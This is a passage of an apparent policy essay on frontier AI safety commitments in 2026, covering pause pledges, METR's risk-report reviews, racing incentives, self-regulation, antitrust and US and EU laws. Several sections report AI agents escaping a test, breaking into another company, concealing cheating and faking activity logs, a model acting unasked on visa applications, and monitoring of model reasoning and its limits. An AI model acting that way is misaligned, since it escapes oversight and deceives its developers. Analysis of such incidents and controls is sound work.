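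A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. A company may guard its model weights very well but have good reason not to publish how, since a detailed description could help a thief. The companies had promised public reports under just one of the eight commitments. The scores could also be too generous, because they are based on the companies' own accounts, which nobody checked. Even an accurate account doesn't show whether a company did anything because of its promise. All 16 companies published something about what their models can do, for example, but this also helps them sell the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

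A yes-or-no score also barely reflects how carefully a company tests. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, when they used to get months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, but a company can earn the same point for red-teaming whether it tests for four days or four months. Because the evidence ends in 2024, the scores don't cover any of the models involved in the incidents of 2026.

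### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its policy's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (original wording quoted in PC Gamer). Semafor reports that one of the company's board members defended the change as a move to more flexible responses, instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Anthropic said the AI industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for in 2023. It also argued that a careful company that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

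The argument about pace has some force. If Anthropic stopped for a year and a less careful company took the lead, the public might be in more danger. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard. Pausing only if competitors do is a different promise. Anthropic had also promised at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. That commitment is hard to reconcile with the new policy, although a company that sets its own threshold can always raise it.

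Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic did make the change openly. It publishes the current and earlier versions of the policy, most with the differences marked. These show that it issued three more revisions by the end of May and that another took effect in July. Anyone can therefore check what the company currently promises, but those promises may have changed by next year.

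### OpenAI pauses its training twice

In August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. According to SmarterX's summary of the company's announcement, OpenAI had early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. After the two weeks, smaller reinforcement learning runs went ahead, but the largest planned run stayed on hold.

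When tests suggested that a model was near a threshold, OpenAI stopped to improve its safeguards, which is how a framework is supposed to work. The main improvement was in monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes software that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of one). The software passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the training run or test immediately, as Fortune (2026) reports.

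This monitoring would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. But it needed a lot of computing power, which OpenAI expected to be about 20% of the amount used to run the models being monitored. It also may not work, since a model's written reasoning is not always an accurate guide to what it is trying to do, as Fortune points out. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and had tried to reduce it in training.

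OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A three-year-old framework probably does need rewriting. Still, a company that may just have reached an inconvenient threshold has an obvious motive to move it, and outsiders will need to compare the old thresholds with the new ones. (OpenAI has a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by Californian and European law.)

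Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. That month, one of its models sent most of its visa applications to the State Department, and Anthropic did not find out until late September.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it paused training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

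No law required either pause, and both must have delayed OpenAI's work on its models. The pauses are good evidence that the company will stop work when something has gone wrong, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a worrying test result alone. The August pause followed both a break-in and a test result, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

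After Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, its risk reports became more important, because the public now had to rely on the company to disclose how close it was to danger. In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. The company's best estimate was just under two. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

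METR, the nonprofit whose president testified about Hugging Face, read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

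The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but someone who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic was still below its threshold, when the company believed it might have passed it. Anthropic could have told the public about that doubt in one more sentence.

METR published the review on 5 November alongside a larger study, for which it had examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, which under its policy requires only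 that it expect the speed-up. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Without METR, the public would probably not have learned how the two versions of the report differed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and even a safety reason, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the conclusion. METR did keep the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

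Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review of another part of the August report, on models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. Outside criticism may also improve what a company publishes. METR (2026) updated its review of the February risk report to anticipate changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

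### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei explained that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

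Anthropic delayed training because safety had fallen behind, which is close to what the promise abandoned in February would have required. But the company was free to do otherwise, so nobody could have counted on the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) does write that the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. That promise is weaker than the one from 2023 because it specifies no test or threshold and depends on what the company's leaders believe.

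Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He adds that this is probably a slight underestimate.

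Both could be right, because Amodei was talking about Anthropic's position in the race and the forecasters were estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic has delayed one stage of training without stopping its research, so the run that starts in January can use whatever its staff have learned by then. The estimate of two or three days is therefore a good reason not to call the delay a pause in AI progress. The delay may still have been useful, since its main purpose was to make the weights harder to steal and the model better aligned, and a forecast of dates cannot measure either.

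Friedman would have asked what the shareholders thought. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading has many causes, but there was no sign that investors felt cheated.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. That is considerably more than the effect of the six-week delay.

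In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was unimpressed by the 14-day waits, which would add up to 84 days if there are six more generations of models before people lose control of AI. Amodei suggests waits of 60 to 90 days, but as a legal requirement for every company. Häggström objects that a company on course for disaster should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. His objection holds if he is right about the danger and a delay by one company would delay the disaster. Anthropic disputes both points.

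The sceptics also made milder criticisms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked in September whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that the company calling for a slower race was in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. That fits the events of 2026 fairly well.

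A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake delay. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators based inside the company, who could provide a better check. They may be able to find out what it had planned for November and publish the answer, if Anthropic lets them.

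## Why competition weakens voluntary safety and what could hold it

Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause. The explanation served Anthropic's interests, but it may also have been true, because competition can give two companies good reason not to be careful even when both would like to be.

Suppose only two companies train frontier models. Each must decide whether to test its next model thoroughly or to cut corners and release it early. The numbers show how well each company does, counting everything its managers care about.

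| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A cuts corners | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Company B is careful, Company A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by cutting corners, since it reaches customers first. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners in either case, and so does B. They end up with 2 each, although if both had been careful, each would have gotten 3.

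Suppose a regulator fines any company that cuts corners. A fine of 2.5 reduces the 5 to 2.5 and the 2 to −0.5, so A does better by being careful whatever B does. The fine has to be above 2, because a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful gets 5 instead of 3. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine has to be above 8.

The public does not appear in the table. In the earlier example, a company with no rivals would still have lost money by buying the $500 million safeguard. Solving the problem in the table would therefore give the public only as much safety as the companies want, which may be too little.

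### What could change the payoffs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the general version of this table. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from being careful, and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, from cutting corners. Cutting corners is better by 1 + *p*, so with these payoffs, more trust in B only increases A's incentive to cut corners.

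Trust starts to matter if customers leave a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful, reducing its payoff from 5 to 2.5. Being careful is then A's best reply to a careful rival, though cutting corners is still its best reply to a careless one. A does better on average by being careful if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful.

Recruits, like customers, can push companies to adopt responsible practices. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since researchers are scarce and many care about safety, but Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's good influence. The approach can also work only for practices that recruits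 have heard of. He concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Repeated dealings also help. Suppose A and B play this game with every new generation of models, using the original payoffs. Each is careful until the other cheats, and after that is never careful again. A gains 2 now by cheating (5 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Cheating is therefore a mistake if A expects more than two further rounds on average and neither company knows which will be the last. It becomes tempting if A thinks the next model might settle the race. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single game than a repeated one, and progress has since become faster.

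They also pointed out that drug companies race each other to market without, for the most part, skimping on safety, probably because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made failures expensive. Coming second can even be an advantage, since a latecomer learns from the leader's mistakes. And managers and staff are not interested only in profit. (Askell and colleagues assumed that they were in order to examine a bad case, and worried that treating companies this way could make it come true.)

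Even so, there is reasonable evidence that AI companies feel the pressure. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. No developer did (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*), and none could have been confident that the others would follow. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading developer can resist the pressure, at least for that long.

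### What outsiders cannot see, and who decides

Customers, recruits and rivals can punish a company for cutting corners only if they find out. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Waiting to see which aeroplanes crash is a bad way to learn about a danger that might be catastrophic. Rivals cannot judge a company's safety much better than customers can. If company B releases a model early, company A cannot easily tell whether B skimped on testing or simply had more chips. If A wrongly concludes that B skimped, it may start cutting corners in response.

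Even a company that hides nothing has to judge whether its own precautions are good enough, when a great deal of money depends on the answer. The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that anyone can do this reliably. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei can be sincere and still do this, because a manager who honestly believes that the world is safer with her company in front will tend to read the evidence as a reason to continue.

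In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as regulators place supervisors inside some banks. This would help outsiders see what the company is doing. But, as Karpf objects, bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. An evaluator who finds that an AI company has cut corners can tell people, which may embarrass the company, but that embarrassment may well amount to a penalty of less than 2.

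BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the government's early access to models under the June executive order. A review lets officials learn about a model, but to hold a company to account they also need standards to judge it by and a way to act on their judgement. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and recommends more of them, so it is not neutral, but its distinction between review and accountability is sound.

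### Boards, benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

A company can try to restrain itself through its board. The September accord calls for each signatory to have an independent board committee on safety. Such a committee could ask difficult questions and, if the board gave it the power, delay a release. But in an ordinary company shareholders elect the directors. A member of the public who thinks the board is risking her safety has no vote and cannot sue the directors for breaching their duties to the company.

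Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and with a public benefit named in its charter. This partly answers Friedman, because an executive who buys the $500 million safeguard is spending the money of people who bought shares in a company with a declared public purpose. But the legal form permits her to be careful more than it forces her to be, since courts will accept almost any balance struck by informed directors with no personal stake in the decision. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, so the retired teacher in Leeds has no claim.

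Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of the directors, eventually a majority, which is enough to replace the chief executive. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company and certain long-standing shareholders could go to court to enforce the trust, but the public could not. Nobody outside the company could make the trustees act if they were too timid or too trusting.

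A board's legal powers can also be hard to use. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had the legal right to do. It said he had not been candid with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Any board that tries to stop a profitable model for safety reasons could face a similar revolt.

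Public officials sometimes have more leverage. When OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about how its directors would handle safety. They could do this because they supervise charities and a charity controlled OpenAI. They don't have the same power over Google or Meta, which no charity controls.

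### An industry body with a government supervisor

The proposed remedy that has attracted most interest is a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body with compulsory membership whose rules a government agency must approve. Thomas (2026) proposes one in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

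A firm cannot deal in securities for the public without joining FINRA, and more than 3,000 firms have joined. Their fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's. FINRA writes rules on matters from record-keeping to fraud. Minor changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major revisions first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects and investigates its members. It can fine a broker, order it to repay customers, suspend it or permanently ban it from the business. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

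In Thomas's version, Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above a certain size to join an industry body. This would most likely be the Frontier Model Forum, which already includes every major American developer except xAI. For example, if a member's new model scored above a set level in a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the member would have to run further tests and fix any problems they revealed before releasing it. If the member released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body did nothing, the agency could sue.

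This plan addresses the problem in the table, because B cannot gain by staying outside and would lose far more than 2 if banned from the industry. Inspectors would also see things that customers and rivals cannot. The agency's approval also matters legally, because American constitutional law limits how much regulatory power Congress can give a private body. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, has written a paper on whether an AI version of FINRA would survive a constitutional challenge. In the abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' precautions. If he is right, the private body would need to be independent enough to do that work while still being supervised closely enough to be constitutional.

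Self-regulation in finance has a mixed record. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide at their customers' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the board of FINRA's predecessor, the industry body that was supposed to be policing the dealers. Bernard Madoff, a prominent member of the industry, ran an enormous fraud for years, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office after the fraud collapsed. The SEC had missed it too, so a second layer of supervision does not help much if both layers trust the same people. Thomas regards these scandals as lessons for designing a new body, and reports that the SEC has repeatedly judged the system better than the alternatives. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace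 a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but denies that they can replace public oversight.

Experience in other industries suggests that how well self-regulation works depends on who supervises it. Askell and colleagues contrast the body that American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another's plants with Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry. The nuclear body has generally had the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors its work and can impose real penalties.

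An AI body would face a difficulty that FINRA does not, because it might have only a dozen members, each rich and politically powerful. Thomas would give every member a seat on the board, so the board would need at least 13 independent directors to outvote a dozen companies. Staff on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules, because few other people know enough. The body would also struggle to suspend a member that paid a large part of its budget and supplied software to much of the government.

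Thomas answers that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that someone like Madoff could not hide among them. That is right about a single cheat, which its rivals would be glad to report. The argument is less reassuring when most members share a weakness, such as poor protection of model weights, for which Wang and colleagues gave low scores. If most members of a new body were that far behind, few would be eager to propose a strict rule on the subject. The agency would have to be able to write one itself, and would need its own experts to know that a rule was missing.

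Something like this looked possible in the summer of 2026. The administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) predicted that the industry might soon agree. But the September accord left each company to supervise itself, with help from auditors it chooses. Dattani's *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) proposes instead that the companies insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Since each member's money would be at stake, all of them would have a reason to object to a reckless member.

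### The antitrust obstacle

If companies A and B both prefer 3 to 2, they could agree to be careful. But two petrol stations in a price war could draw the same table, with "keeps prices high" in place of "is careful". They too would be better off with an agreement, but motorists would not, and antitrust law exists largely to stop agreements of that kind. An agreement on safety is different because the public loses when companies compete by skimping on tests, though companies that want to fix prices also tend to claim that the public will benefit.

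The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits against its damage to competition. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a court could easily see a joint pause in AI development that way. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. When a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

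A company that pauses alone does not violate the antitrust ban on agreements that restrain trade, because it has made no agreement. But if it wants its rivals to pause too, it will want firm promises, notice when someone's model fails a test, checks that everyone has stopped, and consequences for cheating. These terms would make it rational for the companies to trust one another, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement. A company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

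The risk became less theoretical in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own.

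The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and four executives saying similar things in public on a Saturday is weak evidence of one. If it were enough, no chief executive could praise a rival's safety proposal without legal risk. Still, even a weak lawsuit can be expensive, and lawyers who read about this one will probably advise their clients to say less to each other.

Amodei had anticipated this difficulty, and in the same essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy,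 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). According to a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration later called the companies' efforts "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted to keep out new competitors. A company with a lead does have something to gain if everyone agrees to slow down.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. In December 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their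 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have been working on new ones.

Antitrust guidance would work for much of the cooperation that developers might want. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have limited the tests because they feared regulators. A letter from the Justice Department could settle such fears about joint testing or sharing incident reports. It would do less for a joint pause, because it tells companies what federal officials will do but does not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. An existing statute protects joint research from the harshest antitrust treatment but expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause.

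Congress could also require every developer to stop when its model crosses a specified threshold. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Such a law would cover rivals that would otherwise cut corners on safety, and a court could enforce it. Even the subscribers who sued say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress for regulation.

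## How a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and so has the European Union. These laws turn parts of what companies had already promised into legal duties. A company can also be liable under older laws against deceiving customers and investors if it makes a false statement about safety, even one that no AI law required.

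### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is much as if the town council in the dog example, instead of requiring muzzles, told every owner of a large dog to write his own rules for walking it, post them on his gate and obey them.

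New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same framework and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
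|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| "Large" developers | Revenue above $500 million a year | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |

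The New York penalties come from a secondary summary, AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. An operation is a single calculation that a computer does during training. Ten thousand AI chips, each running at 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

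In California, the framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also address risks from using models inside the company, so the law covers more than the 2023 commitments, which focused on release. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved.

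None of this obliges a company to choose a strict threshold. A California State Assembly committee, analysing an earlier draft, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. But once a company has chosen a threshold, the Attorney General can sue it for ignoring that choice. Under Public.Law's reproduction of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its framework or report an incident. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but it faces no penalty under that section for failing to do so.

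Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards required by the company's own Preparedness Framework. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026, which Altman described as the first to reach the framework's "High" category for cybersecurity. The framework requires extra safeguards for models in that category, designed to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research.

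OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had no definitive way to measure such independence, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and California does not appear to have announced any finding since.

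If the dispute reached a court, the judge would have to decide who benefits from unclear wording. Courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it, and the same approach would count against OpenAI. But courts are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53 excuses statements that a company makes about its framework reasonably and in good faith, but this exception would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

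SB 53's incident-reporting rule has a more obvious gap. At a hearing on 10 August about the Hugging Face break-in, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Most of the incidents that a developer must report involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The one other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

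OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating, and METR found that they had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive anyone, so the exception for tests does not obviously apply. Snow's answer therefore seems to depend on whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Several hundred agents escaped from a test and spent days breaking into another company, which seems like reasonable evidence of that risk. In fairness, Snow answered before METR's report came out later that month.

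The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed the incident and gave investigators access, on condition that they not examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

New York will require incident reports within three days, but the definition in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* follows California's wording. The shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that fall outside that definition. New York's law is more promising in another way, because the new office can write rules to implement it and may be able to clarify which incidents count without waiting for the legislature. Large developers will fund the office, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's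 *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

### The European AI Act and its Code of Practice

In California, a company's own framework largely determines what it must do. The European Union's AI Act imposes the duty first and then lets companies show how they meet it. A developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) points out that the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The ten thousand chips would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

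These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's wording is very general, however, and a company told to "mitigate" systemic risks may reasonably ask what would be enough. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must show that it has another adequate way of meeting them.

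Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both. A company that declined to sign the September accord in Washington would have had no equivalent duties.

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter concerns who is responsible for risk inside a company. Signatories have to assign four jobs:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body, which supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
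- **Ownership** goes to executives whose own work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They have to manage it.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** goes to someone like the head of internal audit, who checks whether the whole process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

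Suppose a head of research wants to start a test with 10,000 agents, but the monitoring software is not ready. Under this arrangement, she is responsible for the risk. But she has a strong incentive to believe the test will be fine, so an executive who gains nothing from the test must oversee how she handles the risk. Signatories must give each of these people enough staff, money and information to do the job, and must let employees raise concerns without retaliation.

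Commitment 8 of the Code resembles the September accord, which also calls for an internal team, a board committee and outside auditors. The Code is more careful to separate the people who create a risk from those who monitor it, and a regulator can ask a signatory to show what it has done. If something goes wrong, the Commission fines the company, but Commitment 8 does not make the head of research personally liable.

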